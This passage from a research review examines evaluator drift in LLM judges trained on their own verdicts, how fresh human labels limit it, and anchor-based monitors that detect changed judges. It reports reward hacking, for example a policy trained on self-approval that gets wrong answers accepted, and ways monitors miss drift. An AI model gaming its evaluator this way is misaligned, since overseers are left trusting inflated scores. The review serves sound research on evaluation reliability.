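These results contrast with Navarro and colleagues' simulations, in which a stubborn minority could pull everyone toward its preference. Liu and Han think a model could dominate only if its influence built up in the other models' weights, and restarting those models prevents this. They point to earlier experiments in which models converged when they kept their previous weights or shared a growing memory. Their study didn't test continued training, and its models learned from only a small amount of text in each generation, so a dominant supplier might still steer models under heavier training.

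The shared direction came largely from a penalty for repeating words, which the researchers had applied to all the generated text regardless of supplier. The penalty affected function words most because sentences repeat them most. When the researchers removed it, the models used more function words in each generation instead of fewer, although they also began to repeat themselves. A prompt or scoring format shared by all the evaluators in a chain could have a similar effect. If it discouraged middling scores, for example, the standard might become more extreme whichever model supplied most of the verdicts.

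## Evaluators trained on their own judgments

The chains of retrained models described so far either had no evaluator or kept the same one throughout. Some training methods also retrain the evaluator, often because one model both writes the answers and judges them. In several experiments of this kind, researchers tested the judge against fixed labels before and after training. These are the closest existing tests of evaluator drift.

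A judge may approve more answers after training because its standard has become more lenient, or only because the *policy*, the model that writes the answers, has adapted to it. One way to tell is to show the new answers to the original judge. If the original judge approves them about as often as the trained judge does, the rise came from the change in the policy.

### How a model learns from its own verdicts

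Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding training in 2024. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, then acts as a judge and scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair, and DPO makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. The updated model then writes and scores a new batch, and the process repeats. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn that this approach can reinforce the judge's biases.

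The loop directly trains the model only to write better answers, but its judging can still change because both roles use the same weights. Meta-rewarding training, which Wu and colleagues also proposed in 2024, trains the judging as well. As Silva and colleagues describe it, the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and decides which one follows the rubric better and reasons more consistently. It makes each comparison in both orders to reduce the effect of position. The results are used to give each judgment a chess-style rating, and pairs of better and worse judgments become training data. Wu and colleagues also found that the model preferred longer judgments, and they had to correct for this.

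Meta-rewarding raised the model's win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Other language models judge both benchmarks, so the higher win rates mean the answers improved by an outside model's standard. They don't measure whether the trained judge agreed with people more than before.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In an idealised version of such an update, with step size $\eta$, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

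$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta \log \pi_t(y \mid x)} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+\eta}$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 1, so each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model starts by giving two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, whether or not that answer is better. The loop behaves like a chain of maximising learners, which can turn a slight preference into an almost universal one.

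### Less noise, firmer biases

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained evaluators on their own verdicts, without human labels. The evaluator reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. In the simplest version, used as a baseline, it judges each pair several times, the majority verdict becomes the label, and training rewards verdicts that match the label. The paper's own method also bases the label on the average of all the pair's earlier labels, starting with the original model's. It adds a small reward for critiques that resemble the others written for the same pair.

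They tested the evaluators on five benchmarks, one of which consists of pairs that people had compared. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Evaluator | Training labels | Human preference pairs | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ground truth | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Own majority verdicts | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Liang and colleagues' method | 65.1 | 71.0 |
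| Qwen3-8B | None | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ground truth | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Own majority verdicts | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Liang and colleagues' method | 67.7 | 73.5 |

With plain majority voting, the smaller evaluator improved on average but agreed with people slightly less often. The larger one improved on both measures, though it fell from 78.8 to 74.2 on another of the five benchmarks. These differences are small, so chance could explain some of them. But one would also expect mixed results if majority voting both removes an evaluator's inconsistency and strengthens its biases.

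Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a judge picks the human-preferred answer 60% of the time on 80% of pairs, but only 40% of the time on the other 20%, where a bias misleads it. The next judge learns the majority verdict from nine attempts by the first judge at each pair, and is then right as often as that majority was.

| Type of pair | Original judge | After one round | After two rounds |
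|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% of pairs) | 60% | 73% | 94% |
| Misleading (20% of pairs) | 40% | 27% | 6% |
| All pairs | 56% | 64% | 76% |

Overall accuracy keeps rising toward a limit of 80%, but the judge ends up almost always wrong on the misleading pairs. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this failure.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) presents a theoretical analysis in which a reward model that starts above 50% accuracy can improve by learning from its own most confident labels. In the paper's experiments, reward models that began with 15% of the available human labels improved on a validation set, although later rounds helped little and sometimes made them worse. The judge in the illustration meets the 50% condition on average, with 56% accuracy, but not on the misleading pairs. An evaluator can therefore meet the condition overall and still move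 further from the human criteria on particular kinds of case.

Keeping old labels may help. When Liang and colleagues gave the smaller evaluator a memory of earlier labels, without the reward for similar critiques, it scored 64.1 on the human pairs, compared with 61.8 for majority voting. The memory somewhat resembles Chazelle and Wang's chain in which learners can choose any earlier member as their teacher, because the original model's verdicts still count.

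Developers of reward models already treat the spread of errors as a practical problem. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which retrains a reward model in rounds on its own labels, calls it a principal challenge and filters out unreliable labels and weak explanations. *West-of-N* (2024) reports that a reward model got worse when it was trained on ordinary pairs of answers labelled by an earlier model. It didn't get worse when the earlier model scored many answers to each question and passed on only the highest- and lowest-scoring, which it was less likely to put in the wrong order.

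*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) keeps only confident labels for a different reason. It argues that a model trained on all of its own labels would perform as it did before. That outcome is closer to the persistence Roe and colleagues found for most planted traits than to the harm in *West-of-N*. In either case, a confidence filter mainly removes cases where the judge is unsure, so it will keep errors if a bias makes the judge confidently wrong.

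### Judges that learn from pairs with a known order

The experiment whose structure most resembles a transmission chain is *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), in which Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained five generations of judges, starting each one from the same model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. To build training pairs in which they could presume one answer was better, they had a model answer a real user's question, then write a slightly different question and answer that one well. The second answer should be a worse reply to the original question.

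The current judge then wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair. Wang and colleagues kept one that picked the right answer, discarded the pair if none did, and trained the next judge on the kept judgments. (A different model wrote the judgments for the first generation.) So each judge learned how to reason from its predecessor, but the predecessor never determined which verdict was correct.

They tested every generation on the same three benchmarks. Two of these, HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench, measure agreement with human ratings or preferences.

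| Judge | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Generation 1 | 83.9 | 68.4 | 79.0 |
| Generation 2 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| Generation 3 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| Generation 4 | 87.7 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Generation 5 | 88.3 | 71.0 | 78.9 |

The standard clearly changed, but there is no sign that it moved away from human judgments over the five generations. Agreement with people rose on HelpSteer2 and stayed roughly level on MT-Bench. The judges gained most on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 on difficult chat questions and slipped from 97.6 to 96.6 on easy ones.

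The filter rejects judgments that prefer an answer to the wrong question, so a judge that stopped taking relevance into account would soon have no judgments to pass on. The pairs are a much weaker test of other criteria, such as how much completeness an answer should give up for brevity. The filter could miss a drift on those criteria, though a large one would probably have lowered agreement with people on MT-Bench.

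*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judges that assess answers about images. The first of four rounds brought the largest gain, an average of 10%, and each later round added about 3%. Some abilities improved much more than others.

Chu and colleagues trained three models together for ten rounds: a Challenger that wrote tasks, a Solver that answered them, and a Judge that scored the answers. The Judge began as an existing reward model and continued from its previous weights each round. They based its training labels on two assumptions: that the Solver's answer to a task was better than the Challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks was better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. They never used the Judge's own scores as labels, to keep its biases out of its training.

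The Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark with fixed labels, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Nearly all of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and accuracy on these rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%, on easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one. The Judge apparently came to rely less on style, so its standard moved in the direction people would want.

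The labels were less reliable than this result suggests. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, it rated the Solver's above the Challenger's in 88% of the comparisons it decided at first and in about 66% later. It rated the assembled answer higher in only 21% of first-round comparisons, and in fewer than half until the fourth round. By that measure, many early labels trained the Judge to rank answers in the wrong order. These labels may have done so little damage because each round trained the Judge on only about 500 pairs.

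J-Zero also shows a drawback of freezing a judge. With a frozen Judge, the Solver stopped improving after about three rounds and finished 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the frozen Judge no longer being able to distinguish the Solver's good answers from its bad ones.

### When only the policy changes

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a model whose approval of its own answers rose sharply after training, though their accuracy did not improve. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics questions without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low, and then judge its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202.

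A change in the answers can explain this without a more lenient standard. Zhou showed the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. Judges from other model families, which took no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. Since none of these judges had changed, the increases must have come from changes in the answers. This is the judge drift that Kleinkop and colleagues describe, except that here the training itself changed the cases.

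In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct result. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy stopped widening, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO alone.

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple limit. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

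$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 percentage points, and the observed gap was about 74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was 9 points. Inflation doesn't always occur when accuracy is low. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

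Zhou largely prevented the problem by requiring the judge to work out its own answer before accepting anyone else's. The original judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, and a policy trained against such a judge didn't learn to get wrong answers accepted. This works only when the judge can find the answer itself, which rules out much of the open-ended work that developers ask judges to assess.

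*Pride and Prejudice* reports a similar gap in self-revision experiments that involved no training. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 went from overrating its translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale to overrating them by 14.6, while a human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations.

### When the judge changes along with the policy

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) also used one model as policy and judge, but they tested the judge itself before and after training. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel and compared every pair in both orders. Training made the model more likely to write the winning arguments, and the updated model judged the next batch.

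To compare the judges with humans, they used 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. On 6,433 of these pairs, neither the original judge nor the trained judge changed its choice when the order of the arguments was reversed. On those pairs, the original judge chose the human-preferred argument 82.4% of the time and the trained judge 82.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

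But the trained judge left 47.3% of all pairs undecided, up from 33.5% before training, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the arguments. Training hardly moved the standard on the pairs both judges could decide, but it made the judge less reliable. The stable figure covers only 43% of the pairs, so a shift on the harder ones might not show up in it.

The policy changed more visibly. Its arguments used "must" and "should" far more often, a style that the judge's verdicts had rewarded. On difficult moral choices from another dataset, reversing the options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. The model was therefore more consistent as a policy, even though it had become less consistent as a judge. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

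Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, found much larger losses in four small and mostly older code models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. Some chains had no filter. Others selected programs using a fixed check, such as whether the program compiled, or let the model choose the ones it rated best. They measured these losses on programming problems with automatic tests.

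Every chain ended below its starting point. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B initially solved 37% of the problems in one test set. After five rounds it solved 4% with no filter, 10% with the compilation check and 12% when it reviewed its own work. Self-review gave the best final result on that test for three of the four models, but on a second test two of those three did worse with self-review than with no filter.

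Song and colleagues prove that self-review can stop having any effect. If $p(c)$ is the probability that the model writes a program $c$, and $r(c)$ is the probability that its review accepts it, the accepted programs follow the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}$$

When $r(c)$ is the same for every program, it cancels and $q(c)$ equals $p(c)$. A reviewer that approves 90% of good programs and 90% of bad ones therefore leaves their proportions unchanged.

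By the fifth round, Qwen's self-review may have been close to this. Of the programs it accepted, 32% ran successfully, compared with 33% in the unfiltered chain and 90% in the chain with the compilation check. These figures don't show that the review had deteriorated, because it may never have selected for programs that run. Song and colleagues argue that a self-reviewing model accepts more as its code gets worse. But their main self-review filter was set to keep the best-rated quarter of programs in every round, so its acceptance rate couldn't rise.

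A second filter, which kept programs that the model itself could predict well, accepted 17% of SantaCoder's programs in the first round and 24% in the fifth. The standard could have loosened, or the model could have learned to write code that met it more often. Scoring the fifth-round programs with the original model would help distinguish the two. Chains with a fixed compilation check also declined, so drift in the evaluator can't be the only cause of the decline.

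### The experiment that is still missing

Researchers have run short chains in which evaluators learn from their own verdicts and are checked against human judgments, so evaluator drift has been tested to some extent. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* tracked accuracy over several rounds of self-labelling, but kept only the confident labels. Liang and colleagues' majority-vote baseline is closer to plain inheritance, but it was one continuous training run, and its results cover only the original and final evaluators. Wang and colleagues restarted every generation from the same model, but how they built each pair determined which verdict was correct.

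No published experiment appears to have trained a chain of evaluators by plain imitation for several generations and scored every generation against the same human labels. In such a chain, each generation would start from the same model and learn only from its predecessor's verdicts, with no filter for correctness.

The existing results probably also make self-training look safer than it is, because most of these researchers were trying to build better evaluators. They removed doubtful labels and sometimes chose which version of a model to keep by its performance on held-out data. Chu and colleagues stopped training with each method when its average benchmark score began to fall. These choices are sensible for that goal, but they hide what would happen in an unchecked chain. Methods that made evaluators worse are also less likely to be published.

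The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with small models. Researchers could start some chains from human labels that favour short answers and others from labels that favour long ones, and vary how many verdicts each generation passes on. They would also need to score each type of case separately, because the average score could rise even while a bias grew.

If the two sets of chains ended up with the same preference about length, that would be strong evidence of a pull toward the models' biases. If chains with the same starting labels spread out in different directions, random error would be the more likely cause. If each chain largely kept the preference it started with, the argument for drift over that many generations would look much weaker.

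## How much fresh human judgment keeps a chain in place

The argument for drift assumes that no independent human evidence enters the chain. A developer can add such evidence by having people label some new cases for each new evaluator. These labels limit drift much more if every later generation can use them than if only one generation can.

### Fresh examples mixed with inherited ones

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied chains in which every learner also sees some evidence from the world. They wanted to know when knowledge, like a ratchet, advances over generations without slipping back. In one condition, each learner saw fresh evidence mixed with examples from the previous learner. In the other, each learner saw fresh evidence and inherited the previous learner's beliefs about how plausible every hypothesis was.

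*Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) compares chains in which learners receive a mix of inherited and fresh examples with chains in which they inherit the previous learner's full beliefs and also see fresh evidence. It analyses both mathematically and tests them with people learning how one quantity depends on another. With mixed examples, learners at the end of the chain did no better than someone who had seen only one generation's fresh evidence. When learners inherited full beliefs, the later ones came close to the truth, however little fresh evidence each of them saw.

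The pass-mark example shows why. People want a mark of 70, while the evaluators' prior is centred on 80 and counts for as much as four examples. Suppose each new evaluator sees $n$ examples from its predecessor and $m$ new ones from people, and can't tell which are which. It treats them all as readings of the same mark, so if its predecessor's expected mark was $x_t$, its own is

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{70m + n\,x_t + 80 \times 4}{m + n + 4}$$

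The chain settles at the mark $x^*$ that this equation leaves unchanged:

$$(m+n+4)\,x^* = 70m + n\,x^* + 80 \times 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{70m + 80 \times 4}{m+4}$$

The term $n\,x^*$ appears on both sides and cancels, so the number of inherited examples doesn't affect where the chain settles. The expected mark settles at 75 with four human examples per generation and at 72 with sixteen. An evaluator with no predecessor would reach the same expected marks from the same number of human examples. The inherited examples make no difference because they only reflect how the previous evaluator combined the prior with its own few human examples.

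A chain moves more slowly when each generation inherits more examples. If a chain starts at 70 and each generation gets four human examples, the expected mark after ten generations is 74.9 with sixteen inherited examples and 72.7 with a hundred. Inherited examples also make individual chains fluctuate slightly less. Sampling evaluators that see only sixteen human examples have marks with a standard deviation of 6 points, and adding sixteen inherited examples reduces this to about 5.

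The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many labels a chain needs. The expected mark settles $40/(m+4)$ points above 70, so keeping it within one point takes 36 human examples per generation, and keeping it within half a point takes 76. If the prior were twice as strong, the one-point target would take 72. Only examples that test the criterion count toward these totals, so if it matters in one case in fifty, a developer who picks cases at random would have to label about 1,800 to get 36.

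All this assumes that the evaluators have no information about where each example came from. The developer usually has that information and can give the human examples extra weight. If each of the sixteen counted ten times, the expected mark would settle at about 70.2. But the average of sixteen noisy readings is typically off by about 5 points, and an evaluator that gives those readings more weight also copies more of their error.

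### Passing on beliefs instead of examples

Now suppose each evaluator hands its full beliefs to the next, which uses them as its own prior. The original prior then enters the chain only once, while the human examples add up. After $t$ generations the expected mark is

$$x_t = \frac{70mt + 80 \times 4}{mt + 4}$$

With four human examples per generation, this gives a mark of 75 for the first evaluator and about 70.9 for the tenth, and the mark approaches 70 as the chain continues. A total of 36 human examples brings the mark within one point of 70, whereas the chain with mixed examples needed 36 in every generation.

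In this example, an evaluator can pass on its full beliefs as two numbers, its best estimate of the mark and its confidence in that estimate. Nobody knows how to write down everything a language model believes about what makes an answer good. But Whalen and colleagues point out that passing on full beliefs is equivalent to giving each learner all the evidence anyone earlier in the chain saw. A developer can do that by saving every human label and training each new evaluator on all of them.

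Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes Beppu and Griffiths' broader claim that watching what others do isn't enough for knowledge to accumulate. Bryson argues that if accumulation required people to communicate their beliefs, it would be hard to explain how they first learned to communicate them. Bryson also considers the experiment too short and too weak for its lack of improvement to mean much, and points out that Kirby's simulated languages became more efficient even though no learner described its beliefs.

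Those are good reasons not to generalise from the experiment to all of culture, but they don't affect the pass-mark result, which follows from the stated assumptions. Bryson also argues that receivers can use their expectations to repair errors in a message, as people do when they hear a garbled sentence. In a chain of evaluators, though, repeating this repair also causes the drift.

### When learners pass on only their conclusions

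Real evaluators may pass on something between examples and a full set of beliefs. Whalen and colleagues tested one such case with 927 participants. Each person had to work out which four of eight toy blocks were "blickets". The blocks differed in shape, colour and stripe, so the possible categories, like the species in the amoeba experiment, ranged from those defined by one feature to those that no simple rule describes.

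Each participant saw two, four or six of the blocks placed on a machine, five times each. The machine lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block. Everyone except the first person in a chain also saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight blocks, and knew how many blocks that person had seen tested. The 45 chains ran for 30 generations when each participant saw two blocks tested, 15 when they saw four and 10 when they saw six, so that every chain included the same total number of tests.

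When each participant saw two blocks tested, generations two to six made fewer errors than the first. With four, chains on the two harder categories improved over roughly ten generations, after which Whalen and colleagues found no further improvement. With six, people did well on their own and gained little from their predecessors. In the hardest category with two tested blocks, the participants in each chain saw 60 tests of just eight blocks over 30 generations, yet they did no better than chance on the blocks they hadn't personally seen tested.

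The plateau is less certain than the early improvement, because with only five chains per condition, a small further gain could have gone unnoticed. But the plateau matches the researchers' models of learners who receive only a predecessor's final answer. That answer doesn't show which parts rest on evidence and which are guesses. A new judge that receives its predecessor's rubric has the same problem unless the rubric records which criteria came from human labels.

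A large population can store that missing information. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) analyses learners who pick someone at random from the previous generation and compare that person's belief with a little fresh evidence. The better the belief fits the evidence, the more likely the learner is to adopt it. If the learner doesn't adopt it, they pick someone else and try again.

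In an infinite population, the share of learners who hold each belief then equals the probability a Bayesian would give it after seeing the evidence from every generation. Suppose half of a large pool of evaluators is strict and half lenient, and each generation's new human cases are twice as probable under the strict standard. The odds in favour of strictness double each generation, from 1:1 to about 1,000:1 after ten, even though each evaluator checks only a few cases.

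This works because learners copy a belief whole instead of inferring it again from examples, so their own prior doesn't enter at every step. Hardy and colleagues tested the idea by having 600 people classify imaginary gemstones in three groups, each with ten generations of 20. Each person saw four noisy laboratory results and the answers of a random member of the previous generation, and could ask to see another member's. The model described a substantial share of the choices well. A developer could do something similar by keeping many rubrics in use and copying each one more often the better it fits new human labels. With only a few rubrics, though, a good one could disappear by chance.

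### Keeping old data or replacing it

The table below compares several ways of handling data in the pass-mark example. In every row, the first evaluator learns from sixteen human examples, and each evaluator produces sixteen examples of its own.

| What each later evaluator learns from | 1st evaluator | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's 16 examples | 72.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| 16 examples drawn at random from all those so far | 72.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
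| All examples so far, including the original human ones | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Its predecessor's 16 examples and 16 new human ones | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| All human examples so far, with 16 new ones each time | 72.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 |

Keeping every example from earlier generations stops the expected drift, even if no person labels anything after the first generation. The second evaluator learns from sixteen examples that average 70 and sixteen that average 72, and its prior counts as four more at 80. The average of all 36 is 72, the same as the first evaluator's estimate, and it stays there in every later generation. The chain therefore preserves the first evaluator's error of two points. Only new human labels that stay in the collection bring the estimate closer to 70.

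Experiments on text generation show a similar pattern. In their study of a dominant supplier, Liu and Han summarise work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that models avoid collapse when each generation's data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and found a gradual decline, much like the one in the second row of the table. These studies measured the quality of generated text, so they support the general pattern but not the particular numbers.

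Liu and Han also replaced part of the shared pool in their own chains with human-written excerpts, drawn anew each generation. When human text made up a quarter of the pool, the models drifted 20% less over five generations than in a comparable pool without it. When it made up half, they drifted 42% less.

The models still changed in the same direction, only more slowly. Human text may only delay the drift, or it may eventually stop these chains short of where the others were heading, as the pass-mark formula predicts. Five generations are too few to tell, and Liu and Han ran each mixture only once. The result suggests that a modest share of human data may not be enough to keep a chain in place when each generation's data replaces the last.

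### Detecting a changed judge

Human labels can also reveal drift without being used to train any evaluator. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor for companies that use an LLM judge to track the quality of a product, such as a chatbot. If the average score falls, either the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter, perhaps because its provider quietly updated the model.

Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside a fixed group of human-labelled cases as anchors. As the judge scores new conversations, it also regularly scores an anchor picked at random. The monitor tracks the average gap between the judge's anchor scores and the human ones, which only a change in the judge can shift.

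A company that checks this gap after every new score gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. In one set of simulations, a rolling significance test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor instead places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after $n$ anchor scores has

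$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\bigr)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap on the $i$-th anchor score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ is the average gap when monitoring began. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier scores. This bet wins if the judge has become more lenient, and a second bet with the opposite sign wins if it has become stricter.

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 units, however long the monitoring lasts. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten such bets, so raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

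Li tested the monitor on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and an anchor score after every fifth conversation, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset, typically after about 500 conversations, and in 50 of 60 runs on another. With 50 anchors and an anchor score after every twentieth conversation, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

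Too few anchors can also lead a company to blame the chatbot when the judge has changed. When Li made the judge's scores harsher on the first dataset, the monitor with 50 anchors wrongly flagged the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. The falling scores had set off the chatbot alarm long before the anchor alarm could go off.

Someone who replaces an evaluator deliberately knows when the change happens, so they can run the old and new evaluators on all the anchors at once. But each change may be too small to notice. In the pass-mark chain with 100 inherited examples per generation, the expected mark rises from 70 to 70.4 in the first generation and to 73.2 after ten. If 2% of answers fall within each one-point band near the mark, the first replacement changes fewer than two verdicts on 200 anchors. Ten replacements change about thirteen, but only a comparison with the original human labels would show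 that total.

Li's monitor keeps the same baseline throughout, so small changes in one direction can add up and trigger an alarm. But the baseline is the first judge's average gap from the human labels. If that judge already favoured long answers, the baseline would include that bias, and the monitor wouldn't flag it.

Averages can also hide changes. The average correctness score moved by only 0.008 when Gemini 3.5 Flash took over as judge, yet the two judges scored 30% of the items differently. Some of these differences are probably noise, but they could also include opposite shifts on different kinds of answer.

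### Cases that the anchors don't cover

A judge can pass every test on its anchors and still be wrong about new kinds of answer. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model to the same question. A judge scored a point only if it chose the correct answer regardless of which answer came first.

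The researchers trained three models as judges with three methods each. On difficult mathematics problems, all nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers than on the older ones'. Stronger models may simply make mistakes that are harder to spot, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. But judges trained on the newer answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better on the same test, so the old training data caused at least part of the drop.

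Judges trained on newer answers judged the older answers about as well as judges trained specifically for them. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge worked nearly as well on the newer answers as training a new one from scratch. But nearly all the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data than on new answers to questions that were.

Because each judge stayed fixed during testing, these losses aren't evaluator drift. If the anchors were built from older models' answers, the judge's results on them would stay the same even as it made more mistakes on current models' answers. Singh and colleagues used questions with verifiable answers, so their study doesn't show how quickly a judge of open-ended work goes out of date.

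New human labels can bring a judge closer to human ratings, but updating it with old ones may make it less accurate. In the PromptOps experiments, Kleinkop and colleagues arranged some conversations so that the typical human score changed abruptly partway through. One procedure repeatedly rewrote a Gemma 4 judge's rubric to fit earlier human ratings. The judge's typical error on a five-point scale was 0.34 just before the change and 1.04 just after it, about 11% worse than with the original prompt. The error fell to 0.59 after the procedure rewrote the rubric using newer ratings.

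Quicker updates reduced error in a smaller test with a GPT-5.4-nano judge. A system that rewrote the rubric whenever the last 20 ratings showed a large average error had an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for one that rewrote it on a fixed schedule. Both systems received human ratings for every conversation turn immediately, which few companies could afford.

People may also change what they want. If a company decides that its chatbot should give shorter answers, a judge that follows the new policy will score badly against the old labels. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically for this reason. When doing so, the developer should also have people relabel some of the old cases. Otherwise, a change in the criteria would be hard to distinguish from a change in the mix of cases.

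Anchors are a weaker test if the developer also uses them to choose evaluators. A developer who trains twenty candidates and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 anchors will partly select for luck on those cases. If every generation repeats this with the same anchors, agreement on them can keep rising while agreement on other cases falls. To catch that, the developer needs human labels that play no part in training or choosing the evaluators.
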